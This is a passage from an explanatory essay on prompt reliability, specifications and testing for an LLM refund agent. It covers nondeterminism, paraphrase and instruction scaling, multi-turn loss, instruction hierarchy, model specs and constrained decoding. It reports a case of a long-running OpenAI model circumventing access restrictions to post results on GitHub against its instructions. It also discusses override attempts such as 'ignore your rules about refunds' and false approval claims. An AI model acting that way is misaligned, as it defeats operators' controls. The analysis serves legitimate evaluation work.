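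This slows the model down. In the lab's test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. Zhao and colleagues report that such operations can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to take the slower route. Instead of using batch-invariant operations, Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately and then pad every batch to one fixed size, which gave 15–324% higher throughput. Their method guarantees deterministic answers only if the hardware, software version and number format stay the same.

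Like batching, prompt caching can change a model's output. A server that caches prompts reuses intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt it has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) held the batch size at one and varied only caching. Repeated runs matched in every token with caching off, but with it on, the cached and recomputed versions of 80 multi-step tool tasks often diverged. On one small model, they diverged in 37.4% of tasks at full 16-bit precision and in 82.5% with the weights compressed to four bits. On simple arithmetic problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable effect on accuracy. Stable accuracy is less reassuring for an agent, because one changed token may be part of a tool call whose result affects every later step.

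The best evidence for current commercial models comes from *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026). Suzuki sent 70 prompts to 14 deployments (seven models, each through two services), five times a day on two days. Each prompt asked whether a device's documents met a requirement, and the model had to return a label such as "Satisfied", a reason and quoted evidence. The label changed for at least one prompt in 12 of the 14 deployments. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts produced any difference among the five runs of a single day.

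| Model and route | Label | Cited passages | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |

The evidence changed more often than the verdict, which matters to anyone auditing the verdict later. Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels stayed the same within each day, but one changed between the two days, so a one-day test would have missed the change.

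Most of this variation probably isn't a batch effect. Eight of the deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accept the setting but ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support the setting and DeepSeek's ignores it. With many current models, then, the shop can't select greedy decoding. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), which had models grade the same work by 23 students five times, shows the difference. GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of zero, gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time, while GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, did so for 13.0%.

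On his own server, Suzuki also isolated the effect of batching, using the open model Gemma 4 31B and eight simultaneous senders. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs matched those he got by sending requests one at a time. With it off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label varied on five. Batch invariance made the run take 18% longer. The comparison is well controlled, but Suzuki works for a company and built the deterministic system that the paper recommends, so an independent replication would be useful.

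This test measures repeatability, not correctness, so an agent that pays out $400 without approval every time would pass. It is still worth running first because, as Suzuki points out, if outputs vary anyway, a single difference after a change to the system can't be told from ordinary variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that numerical noise significantly affects token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but has a negligible effect near 0 or 1. The cases that flip are therefore mostly those where no token had a probability close to 1.

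### The same meaning in other words

For the second test, a builder writes a dozen paraphrases of a prompt, runs the same cases with each, and reports all the results. The builder should write the paraphrases before anyone sees a score. *Prompting Considered Harmful* suggests that researchers might register their prompts in advance, as psychologists do with hypotheses.

In 2023 Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, and found that the accuracy of the open model LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Older benchmarks often compare the probabilities of the answer options or search the reply for a fixed pattern. A correct answer in an unexpected form then counts as wrong, and a new prompt format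 can produce many such answers at once.

They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers both in the old way and by asking another model whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under the old scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a model as judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Both methods found little sensitivity on a mathematics benchmark whose rule-based scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, so a judge model isn't essential for steady results.

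Hua and colleagues then had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same every time. They present this as further reassurance, but for the shop, which is responsible for each refund, it is closer to a warning, because about a quarter of the questions went from right to wrong, or back, when the wording changed. Nearly half of the hardest science questions did. The average hardly moves because gains and losses cancel, so these changes are acceptable to someone comparing models on a benchmark.

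Those changes may not all come from the wording, since some answers would have changed if the same prompt had been repeated. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses a design that can separate the effect of wording from this ordinary variation. It asks each model 15 questions about bird flu 30 times unchanged, then asks five variants of each question, also 30 times. Only the variation between variants that exceeds the variation between repeats is due to the wording. The shop could run a smaller version of this test.

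A stricter scoring method gives credit only if the model succeeds on every variant. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises a test of this sort by Dong and colleagues, in which scores fell by up to 61.8%, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model. Part of such a fall comes from the scoring method itself. Even if wording makes no difference, a model that succeeds 95% of the time on each of four variants, independently, succeeds on all four only 81% of the time. Some variants also went beyond paraphrase by adding a distraction or restructuring a requirement. On average, strong models are probably much less sensitive to harmless rewording than the 2023 figures suggest, but the shop still needs to know which of its own cases are exceptions.

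### Many instructions at once

The shop has four rules today, but system prompts grow. Reiter's *Software engineering of prompts* describes how a developer usually finds a failure and adds a rule to fix it, which sometimes causes new errors. To test for this, the builder adds rules in steps, say 5, 10, 20 and 40, and checks every rule at each step. The builder then measures the share of rules that the model keeps and the share of replies that keep all of them. The second share can fall a long way while the first stays high. If a model keeps each of 12 rules 97% of the time, independently, only 69% of its replies keep all 12.

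In the best-known study, IFScale (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 instructions, each to include a particular word in a business report. A program can check exactly whether each word appears. By Kutomanov's account, even the best models followed only 68% of the instructions when given 500, and most errors were omissions. Some reasoning models were almost flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. With 150–200 instructions, the models missed those near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the beginning.

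*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tests whether presenting rules better would help. It varies the number of rules from 10 to 160, the format of the list, and whether the list goes in the system prompt or the user's message. The number of rules mattered most. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost every reply from each of the five models broke at least one, however the prompt presented them. Placement mattered about as much as format, but the better placement differed between models, so no layout seems to be best in general.

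In his own experiment, Kutomanov tries to measure how many rules a model can hold. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules are equally simple and independent of one another, and a program can check every replacement. After 2,958 requests and about 642,000 replacements, he estimates that GPT-4o mini can hold 37–38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, or 18–19 when every word in the text needs replacing. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and the main value of the experiment is probably its method, which would measure newer models on the same scale.

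Such numbers may apply only partly to a shop. Word-replacement rules constantly compete for the same output, whereas rule (b) matters only when somebody wants a large refund. Real rules are also harder to follow individually. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always obeyed a ban on commas when that was its only instruction, but produced the requested number of sentences only 73% of the time. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. The best model tested followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely, according to Kutomanov, and models did worst where the requirements had a complex structure or concerned tool descriptions.

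Models may follow prohibitions more reliably. Kutomanov cites 2026 work by Mittal in which models had to meet formal requirements while solving another task. Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for requirements about the end of the answer, and hardly fell for prohibitions. This is mildly good news for the shop, since most of its rules are prohibitions of a kind. In many cases, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt brought compliance back to 90–100%, so the shop should try this simple fix before anything more elaborate.

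Scoring needs as much care here as it does with paraphrases. In *When Instructions Multiply*, a judge model passed 65.7% of replies to ten simultaneous instructions, while a program that checked the same requirements passed 21.3%. The judge was the better scorer for rephrased answers, which had to be compared by meaning, but it is too lenient on countable requirements. The shop should check rules (a) and (b) with code and keep judges, human or model, for rule (d).

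### Instructions spread over a conversation

Customers rarely state their whole case in one message. The test is to run the same case twice, once with all the facts given at the start and once with them given over several turns, and compare the outcomes.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle instructions that arrive in pieces over several messages. The study took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks for programming, database queries, mathematics and three other tasks, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before he is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give the numbers one at a time. A second model played the user and decided which piece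 to reveal next. With 15 models and ten runs of each case, the study produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Scores fell by 39% on average when the pieces of a prompt arrived over several turns. When the same pieces came as a list in a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so splitting the prompt did little harm by itself. The stronger models lost about as much as the weaker ones, and the two reasoning models did no better. Models tended to guess at missing details early, propose a full answer too soon, and then stick to it when later messages contradicted it.

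The researchers divided the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs of one instruction, or roughly its score on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could still do the tasks but did them much less dependably. With the whole instruction in one message, lowering the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. It helped very little over several turns, where about 30 points remained even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Small differences, such as those caused by batching, have many more chances to grow when each reply feeds into the next.

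Reminders recovered some of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when its pieces were spread over several turns. Repeating all earlier pieces at each turn raised the lower score to 65.3. A single recap at the end raised it to 76.6 instead, but a shop can't know which customer message will be the last.

The simulated users were unrealistic in revealing at most one fact per turn, and these models date from 2025 or earlier. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse, because their simulated user always supplied enough information in the end. The study also differs from the shop's problem in that the task details arrived late, whereas the shop's four rules are in the system prompt from the beginning.

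Kutomanov collects results from other tests of standing rules. In a 2024 study, models answered questions about images while up to six formal requirements accumulated. The share they met fell from 0.81 at the first turn to 0.64 at the twentieth, and repeating all the requirements at the end of the input added 22.3 points. SEQUOR, from 2026, extends this to 50 turns with requirements from real conversations. Compliance with a single requirement fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and with several at once it fell by more than 38%. These figures call for some caution because a judge model did the scoring, and such judges can be lenient. But the earlier programmatic checks also found a decline, and the results suggest that the shop should test its rules on the fortieth message of a chat as well as the first.

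### Instructions that conflict

The last test gives the model two incompatible instructions of different rank, for example a system prompt that requires English and a customer message that asks for French. The builder counts how often the model follows the higher-ranked instruction, then swaps the two and counts again. Without the swap, a model that tends to answer in English anyway would appear to be following the system prompt.

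Vendors train models to apply such a ranking. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and text from tools and web pages last. They produced examples to train the model to follow lower-level instructions that were compatible with the higher ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including kinds left out of the training, though it also refused some harmless requests.

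*Control Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Geng and colleagues, found the ranking much weaker in practice. They gave six leading models pairs of simple, conflicting formatting instructions, one in the system message and one from the user. The models did not consistently follow the system message. They often favoured a particular kind of requirement whichever message it was in, which is the bias that the swap exposes. Appeals to authority or expertise within the text influenced the models more than the division into system and user messages did.

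These six models are now old, and a vendor might reasonably let a user override the developer on format, so the failures may be weak evidence of how a current model would treat a rule about money. Good results on ordinary conflicts are also weak evidence of how a model would handle someone who is trying to cause one. The ranking is a learned tendency and doesn't give commands a separate channel, as parameterised database queries do. Builders who need such a channel have to design it into the surrounding system.

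Such conflicts also occur outside laboratory benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the public project it was working on asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions, circumventing restrictions that should have blocked outside access. OpenAI paused access after incidents like this one and turned them into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and says that training for this kept the model aligned for longer. It restored limited access after adding monitoring of the whole course of a task. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks went well, so readers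 can't estimate how often such failures happen. The case does show that even a capable recent model can follow text it encounters while working instead of an explicit instruction, and that the existing evaluations had missed the problem.

The ranking hardly helps the shop against a customer who falsely claims to have a manager's approval. An order such as "ignore your rules about refunds" conflicts with the system prompt, so a well-trained model has reason to refuse it. The false claim is compatible with rule (b), so if the agent believes it, paying out appears to follow the rules.

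### Running the tests on the support agent

Suppose the shop writes 100 customer messages, each asking for a refund above $100 that no manager has approved, and counts how many of these refunds the agent pays. In a single ordinary run, it pays two. The figures here and in the table are invented.

| Test | What the shop does | Invented result | Guarantee affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input | Sends each message 12 times, unchanged | The agent pays 6 of the messages on some runs and not on others | Repeatability |
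| Other wording | Sends each message once under each of 12 wordings of rule (b) | It pays 11 under some wordings and not under others | Defined meaning |
| Many instructions | Adds 36 rules about tone, returns and gift cards | It pays 9 instead of 2 | Composition |
| Long conversation | Spreads each request over 15 turns | It pays 14 | Enforcement |
| Conflict | Has the customer tell the agent to skip approval | It pays 5 | Precedence |

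The first two rows together suggest that wording accounts for perhaps five of the 11 unstable messages, since six are already unstable across twelve plain repeats. A shop that skipped the first test would blame its phrasing for all 11. The 36 new rules have nothing to do with refunds, yet they more than quadruple the unapproved payments. The prompt lacks composition in the sense that adding rules on one subject can change the model's behavior on another.

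Enforcement is in doubt in every row, since even the best result includes two payments in 100 messages that should have been impossible. At that rate, if the shop receives 300 such requests a month, it would issue about six unapproved refunds. Whether 100 messages are enough to trust the rate is a separate statistical question. The sixth guarantee, stability, can be tested by repeating these five tests on the replacement model.

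Now suppose the customer claims that a manager has said yes, and the agent pays in 20 cases. The shop could add a sentence to the prompt and try again, and it may well get a better number, but it also has to decide what counts as a breach. The script behind these figures counts any single refund call above $100 with no manager's entry in the records. It therefore misses the two $60 refunds on one order, a case that the wording of rule (b) leaves open. If the owner counts those as breaches, the ordinary run might contain five failures instead of two, even though the agent did the same things.

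## Writing down the behaviour that is required

The owner can decide in a minute whether two $60 refunds on one order need approval, but the shop has to record that decision outside the prompt to check the agent against it. The record needs both of the descriptions that *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes: a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification, which describes how to verify the result.

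Some tasks have both a statement specification and a solution specification. "Solve x³ − x = 0" states the task clearly, and anyone can check a proposed answer by putting it back into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" is also a clear statement, but a person who has to ask probably can't tell that "the Mississippi" is wrong. A request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style has neither specification. Rule (b) is a statement specification, and the script that counted unapproved refunds was an incomplete solution specification for it.

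Both descriptions matter for building a system from parts. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a database engine, whose optimiser rearranges each query to make it run faster. The optimiser must not change the answer to any query, and its developers can test for that, so another team can replace it without re-examining the rest of the engine. In the shop's agent, one part might extract the refund amount from a message and another might compare it with $100. If nobody has written down whether the amount includes delivery, each part can work as its builder intended and the agent can still pay out wrongly. If the shop can check only the final reply, it won't know which part to repair.

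*Specifications* argues from cases and doesn't measure the benefit of better specifications. In one case, a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a customer a recent-model car for $1. The paper suggests writing down what makes an offer valid, such as a minimum price, and monitoring the chatbot's offers. A test set might never have included that conversation. *Operationalizing Specifications, In Addition to Test Sets for Evaluating Constrained Generative Models* (2022) argues more generally that a model that performs well on average can still fail catastrophically on particular inputs, so a list of reference answers is only one way to express what people want.

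### Types, logic and where they stop

Rule (a) needs only a type:

`reply = { message: text, order: order_number or none, action: "none" | "look_up" | "refund" | "ask_manager" }`

The vertical bar means "or". Developers usually write such types as a schema, a description of the permitted fields and values that software can read. The schema fully specifies rule (a) but very little else. For example, a reply whose message is "I have refunded your $400" and whose action is "none" fits the schema, but the message is false.

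Rule (b) is a condition on a single action. Programmers call a condition that must hold before an action a precondition, and one that must hold afterwards a postcondition. Rule (b) is a precondition for paying a refund:

∀t ∀o ∀x: Refund(t, o, x) ∧ x > 100 → Approved(t, o, x)

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The letter t stands for a moment in the agent's run, o for an order and x for an amount in dollars. Refund(t, o, x) is true if the agent refunds x on order o at moment t. Approved(t, o, x) is true if, before t, a manager entered an approval in the shop's records for a refund of x on order o. The formula is false for exactly those runs in which the agent makes a refund of more than $100 without such an entry.

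Writing the formula forces several decisions. A refund of exactly $100 needs no approval, and only an entry in the records counts as one. The formula also permits the two $60 refunds. If the owner wants to prevent them, let S(t, o) be the total that the shop has already refunded on order o before t:

∀t ∀o ∀x: Refund(t, o, x) ∧ S(t, o) + x > 100 → Approved(t, o, x)

The first $60 now goes through and the second needs a manager.

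Rule (c) depends on the order of events and on who is reading. Let u be the customer whose account the chat belongs to:

∀t ∀u ∀o: Tells(t, u, o) → Owner(o) = u ∧ ∃s (s < t ∧ Login(s, u))

Tells(t, u, o) is true if the agent sends u information from order o at moment t. Owner(o) is the customer who placed the order. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", so the last part requires that the person in the chat proved they were u at some earlier moment s, which can't be established by checking a single message.

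The weak point is Tells. Copying another customer's address into the chat clearly counts, but the agent might also reveal that an order exists by the way it refuses to discuss it. A stronger version of the rule compares two possible runs. Let D and D′ be two possible states of the shop's records. Write D ≈ᵤ D′ if they agree on everything that u may know, and let Vᵤ(D) be what u sees in the chat, given the same messages from u, when the records are in state D:

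∀u ∀D ∀D′: D ≈ᵤ D′ → Vᵤ(D) = Vᵤ(D′)

Under this formula, changing other people's orders must not change anything that this customer sees. Computer scientists call this noninterference. If the agent samples its replies, Vᵤ is a probability distribution over transcripts. The formula covers leaks that nobody thought to list, but it is too strict. It would forbid the agent from telling this customer that kettles are sold out after somebody else buys the last one, which the agent should do, so the shop has to add stock levels to the things everyone may know. The formula is also harder to check, since one chat log doesn't show what the customer would have seen if the records had been different.

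A formula for rule (d) looks just as easy:

∀t ∀m ∀p: Sends(t, m) ∧ Promises(m, p) → Supports(t, p)

If the agent sends message m at moment t, and m promises delivery p, then the records at t must support p. This rule still doesn't define what counts as a promise or as support. "Most parcels to Leeds take two days" is a general remark, but it can amount to a promise if the customer has just asked whether a present will arrive by Friday. If the carrier estimates Thursday and is late one time in ten, people can reasonably disagree about whether the records support Friday.

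The shop could use a narrower rule that a program can check, such as requiring any date in a message to match the estimated delivery date in the record. This would catch an invented "14 May" but miss "in time for the party", and it would block "we received your return on 3 May". The rule is precise, but it isn't quite what the owner wanted. Alternatively, the shop could keep rule (d) in ordinary language, add examples of acceptable and unacceptable messages, and accept that a person or a model has to interpret it.

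### What happens to requirements that a prompt omits

A prompt doesn't have to state every requirement. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what models do about requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20 and used scripts or language models to check the outputs against all 20. On a sample, the language models' checks agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

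Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, models met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This happened most often with format requirements (70.7%) and much less often with conditional ones (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. This is unfortunate for a shop, because many of its requirements are conditional.

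Unstated requirements were also less stable when the model changed. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Performance on unstated requirements dropped by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. Even the update of GPT-4o from May to August 2024 made the model 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim, and a developer who had relied on that behaviour would have found nothing in the prompt to explain the change.

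Models followed requirements less reliably when the prompt stated many at once, as the earlier tests with many instructions would suggest. Models met requirements 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated one at a time, but GPT-4o met them only 85.0% of the time when the prompt stated 19 together. Yang and colleagues therefore used an optimiser to choose which requirements to state. On the weaker Llama model, this improved the average score by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41–45%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists.

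Their practical advice should stay useful after the figures are out of date. They recommend keeping a stable list of all the requirements, testing every one after each change of prompt or model, and choosing from the list what to put in the prompt. That list would give the shop the separate specification it needs. I wouldn't leave rule (b) out of the prompt just because an agent seems to follow it anyway, since an agent that pays one unapproved refund in a hundred would still pass the 98% threshold.

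### The specifications that developers publish

Model developers face the problem of rule (d) on a much larger scale. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document in ordinary language about how its models should behave. Anthropic publishes Claude's Constitution and replaced it with a new version in 2026. The Model Spec changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August that, among other things, clarified how models should handle false premises.

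The Model Spec combines hard rules that no user or developer can override, defaults that they can, lists of considerations for unclear cases, and short examples of good and bad answers. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the bad answer starts by asking for an ethical justification. Each section also has an authority level, which is used in the ranking of instructions described earlier.

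OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec differs from an abstraction layer, which also has to guarantee its behaviour, because OpenAI explicitly doesn't claim that its models already behave as the document describes. The Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI is aiming for up to three months ahead. It is mainly for people, who can use it to tell whether a surprising answer is intended or a fault.

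Developers use such texts in training in more than one way. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares possible answers against written principles, and its judgements help determine which answers training rewards. In deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, developers train a model to reason about the text of the relevant policies before it answers. In both methods the document influences the model's weights, but it is not executed like code, so developers have to measure how closely the model follows it.

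In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose a minimum standard: a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own document when judged by a model from the same developer. They wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in three documents. Models satisfied their own developer's document 82% of the time for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The comparison between companies is weak because the documents differ. Anthropic's was the 2023 constitution, and Google's was a set of rules from 2022 for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. The prompts also ranged from easy to difficult by design, so the scores don't estimate how often the models break the rules in ordinary use.

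One low score in the study came from a Model Spec clause on preventing imminent harm, which required a disclaimer and only generic advice. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording of the clause and judges that applied it too literally. Using those judgements as a training reward could teach models to give the less useful answer.

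*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own, more recent test, which used 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. In one conversation, the developer wants exactly one haiku per reply and the user asks for three. The grader, a model, received the whole Model Spec and a short note defining compliance for that case (here, one haiku and nothing else). Guo and Wolfe write that in theory the Spec should be enough, but that the notes made the grading more accurate. In Stoica and colleagues' terms, even OpenAI's detailed statement specification needed a separate solution specification for each case.

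The conversations are simple, text-only and not adversarial, and the scores give every prompt equal weight, so 87% is not the share of real conversations that go well. GPT-5 Thinking, the model with the highest score, was also the grader. People had validated the notes on sample answers, which reduces the concern about bias towards its own answers but doesn't remove it.

### Clauses that contradict each other

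A model can't fully comply with a document that requires incompatible things. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts by checking where models disagree. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, such as a request for a paragraph that promises the board a 50% saving with no caveats. They then scored 12 models' answers to each request from 0 to 6 on how strongly they favoured either value.

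Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five failed the check in 0.7% of cases where they disagreed little, and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most. The researchers take this as a sign of faults in the document, since five quite different answers should normally include an acceptable one. In the cases they read, they often found a conflict between the instruction to assume good intentions and the restrictions on dangerous information.

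The 9.7% comes from a majority vote among three judge models, and it would be 49.4% if one judge's objection were enough. The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For example, when a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, OpenAI's o3 passed the resulting outline because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because the omissions made it inaccurate. Two people could easily disagree in the same way.

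Disagreement between models is only indirect evidence that a text is inconsistent, because models may learn different things from a consistent one. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the text itself, in the version of 18 August 2026, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They divided it into 405 rules, each with a precondition and a postcondition in ordinary language. They count two rules of equal authority as inconsistent if, in some possible situation, both preconditions hold and no answer satisfies both postconditions, even when the document's exceptions and examples are taken into account.

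The 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs, so Xie and colleagues grouped related rules and had Claude Opus 5 examine each group five times. It could report a conflict only if it described a concrete situation, explained why no answer would satisfy both rules, and showed that nothing else in the text resolved the conflict. This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. When the same model was given the whole document and asked directly for contradictions, it reported 16, and none survived review. When it was given the groups without the three requirements, it reported 221, of which three were valid.

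| Situation | One clause | The other clause |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants comments added to faulty code, and only code in reply | Change nothing the user didn't ask to change | Code meant to run should have no syntax errors |
| A local law requires an omission and forbids mentioning it | Obey applicable law | Tell the user about legally required omissions |
| A user wants a fictional speech in favour of slavery | Say clearly that such violations are wrong | Don't impose a viewpoint on creative work |
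| A program needs a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" | Translate without comment | Point out false premises |
| A mother who put her child at risk asks to hear that she isn't a bad mom | Polite reassurance is allowed | Don't flatter |

The legal case seems the clearest. The last case doesn't seem to meet the definition, because a model that withholds reassurance does not break a rule that *allows* it. The clause about faulty code also contains the word "typically", which allows some exceptions. Still, Xie and colleagues report that the Model Spec's developers responded positively and began internal discussions. The number of contradictions the method missed is unknown.

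The shop can use the same procedure on a small scale. Suppose it adds a fifth rule that the agent must give a delivery date whenever a customer asks for one. If an order has no date in its record, this rule conflicts with rule (d), and the shop needs to say which rule takes priority.

### Having a model write the formulas

Few shop owners can write formulas like those above, so it is tempting to have a language model translate the rules. The developer gives the model the sentence, a list of the available predicates (Refund, Approved and so on) and a few worked translations. A parser or type checker then rejects any formula that is badly formed, and the model tries again. Xie and colleagues decided against this for the Model Spec, because formal languages tend to flatten the differences between "may", "should" and "must" and to lose defaults and exceptions. A sentence like rule (b) is a much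 better candidate, but a translation can still go wrong:

∀t ∀o ∀x: Refund(t, o, x) → x > 100 ∧ Approved(t, o, x)

Every predicate here is correct and a type checker would accept the formula, but it forbids all refunds of $100 or less. An owner who can't read logic can still expose the mistake by marking an ordinary $30 refund as acceptable. If the definition of Approved also omitted "before t", the formula would allow a refund that a manager approved the day after the agent paid it. The $30 case wouldn't reveal that mistake, so the owner also needs a case with a late approval.

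For this reason, *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) evaluates generated specifications in several ways. Its system works with Lean, a language for writing specifications and proofs that a computer can check. The paper tests whether a formula is valid Lean, how closely it resembles a reference formula, whether the two are logically equivalent, and, where labelled examples exist, whether the formula classifies them correctly. It also records timeouts separately from wrong answers. An error rate for automatic translation means little unless readers know which of these checks it is based on, since the faulty formula above would pass the first and fail the last.

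Even logical equivalence to the reference proves only that two formulas agree, and whoever wrote the reference may also have misunderstood the owner. A proof connects formal statements to each other, but the owner's wish is not a formal statement. Anyone who writes the wish down in logic to compare it with the translation has made another translation, which may also be wrong. Leroy's users similarly have to trust his definition of C. Better tools can't remove this gap, but they can make a serious mismatch less likely.

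One useful method is to produce several translations and look for a case where they give different results. Stoica and colleagues suggest this for ambiguous prompts. If a user asks for a program that counts the word "The" in a file, some of the generated programs will also count "the", and showing the user the difference reveals the missing requirement. The two formulas for rule (b) give different results for the second $60 refund, and the owner doesn't have to understand either formula to say whether the agent should pay it. The method won't reveal a mistake that all the translations share.

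### Specifying too early

All this assumes that the owner knows what to ask for. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026), an article on the software site martinfowler.com, argues that nobody can know this in advance for a large system. A first specification is a hypothesis, because developers discover the real constraints and awkward cases as they build. The article adds that reviewing generated code is a poor substitute for writing it, because reviewers don't have to make the decisions that reveal whether a design works.

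The formulas for rule (b) support this view. They don't require a separate approval for each payment, so if a manager approves one refund of $150, the agent can pay $150 twice on the same order, and Approved will be true both times. An owner might well notice this only after it happens, or after a programmer asks where the system records that someone has used an approval.

The article proposes a domain-specific language (DSL) rather than a return to loose instructions. Developers build this small language gradually as they learn what their field requires. The main example is a language for testing groups of servers that can lose contact with each other. A language model translates an English description of a test into this language, and the compiler rejects a test that, for example, describes an action before naming the client that performs it. The compiler reports the error in terms of servers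 and clients, and the model can then correct it. The article warns that such a language takes effort to design and maintain and works best when it stays small. It relies on the writer's experience with a few tools and includes no measured comparison.

OpenAI similarly compares its Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law. It doesn't expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters, such as communicating uncertainty well or avoiding unpleasant surprises. Stoica and colleagues note that developers also manage to build ordinary software from incomplete specifications. Developers mostly reserve full formal specifications for things like chips and nuclear reactor controls, where failures have severe consequences.

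The argument against specifying early is therefore strongest for requirements that are hard to state and where mistakes do little harm, such as the agent's tone. It is weaker for refunds, because the first formula takes an afternoon to write and is useful despite its gaps. When the owner finds the duplicate payment, a programmer can add the condition that no earlier refund has used the same approval, then run the new formula over old logs to look for other duplicates.

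## Restricting the form of the output while it is generated

The shop can prevent breaches of rule (a) with constrained decoding, in which the code that picks each token excludes any token that would make the record invalid. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, this doesn't depend on the model to comply. Checking old logs with a formula finds a breach only after the agent has committed it.

### From a grammar to a mask

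The shop first turns its reply type into a grammar. As the model writes, a parser keeps track of where the text stands in that grammar. Suppose the reply so far is

`{"message": "I'll look into it.", "order": 5172, "action": "`

The parser is now in a state where only `none`, `look_up`, `refund` or `ask_manager` can follow. The decoding software compares this state with the vocabulary and builds a mask m, with m(t) = 1 for every token t that can begin a permitted value and m(t) = 0 for the rest. It then rescales the surviving probabilities so that they add up to 1, a step called renormalization:

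q(t) = m(t) p(t) / Z, where Z = Σ m(t′) p(t′)

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of the tokens that survive. With invented numbers, Z is 0.8:

| Next token | Model's probability | Mask | After renormalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | 0.50 | 1 | 0.625 |
| `escalate` | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| `ask` | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 |
| `look` | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0625 |
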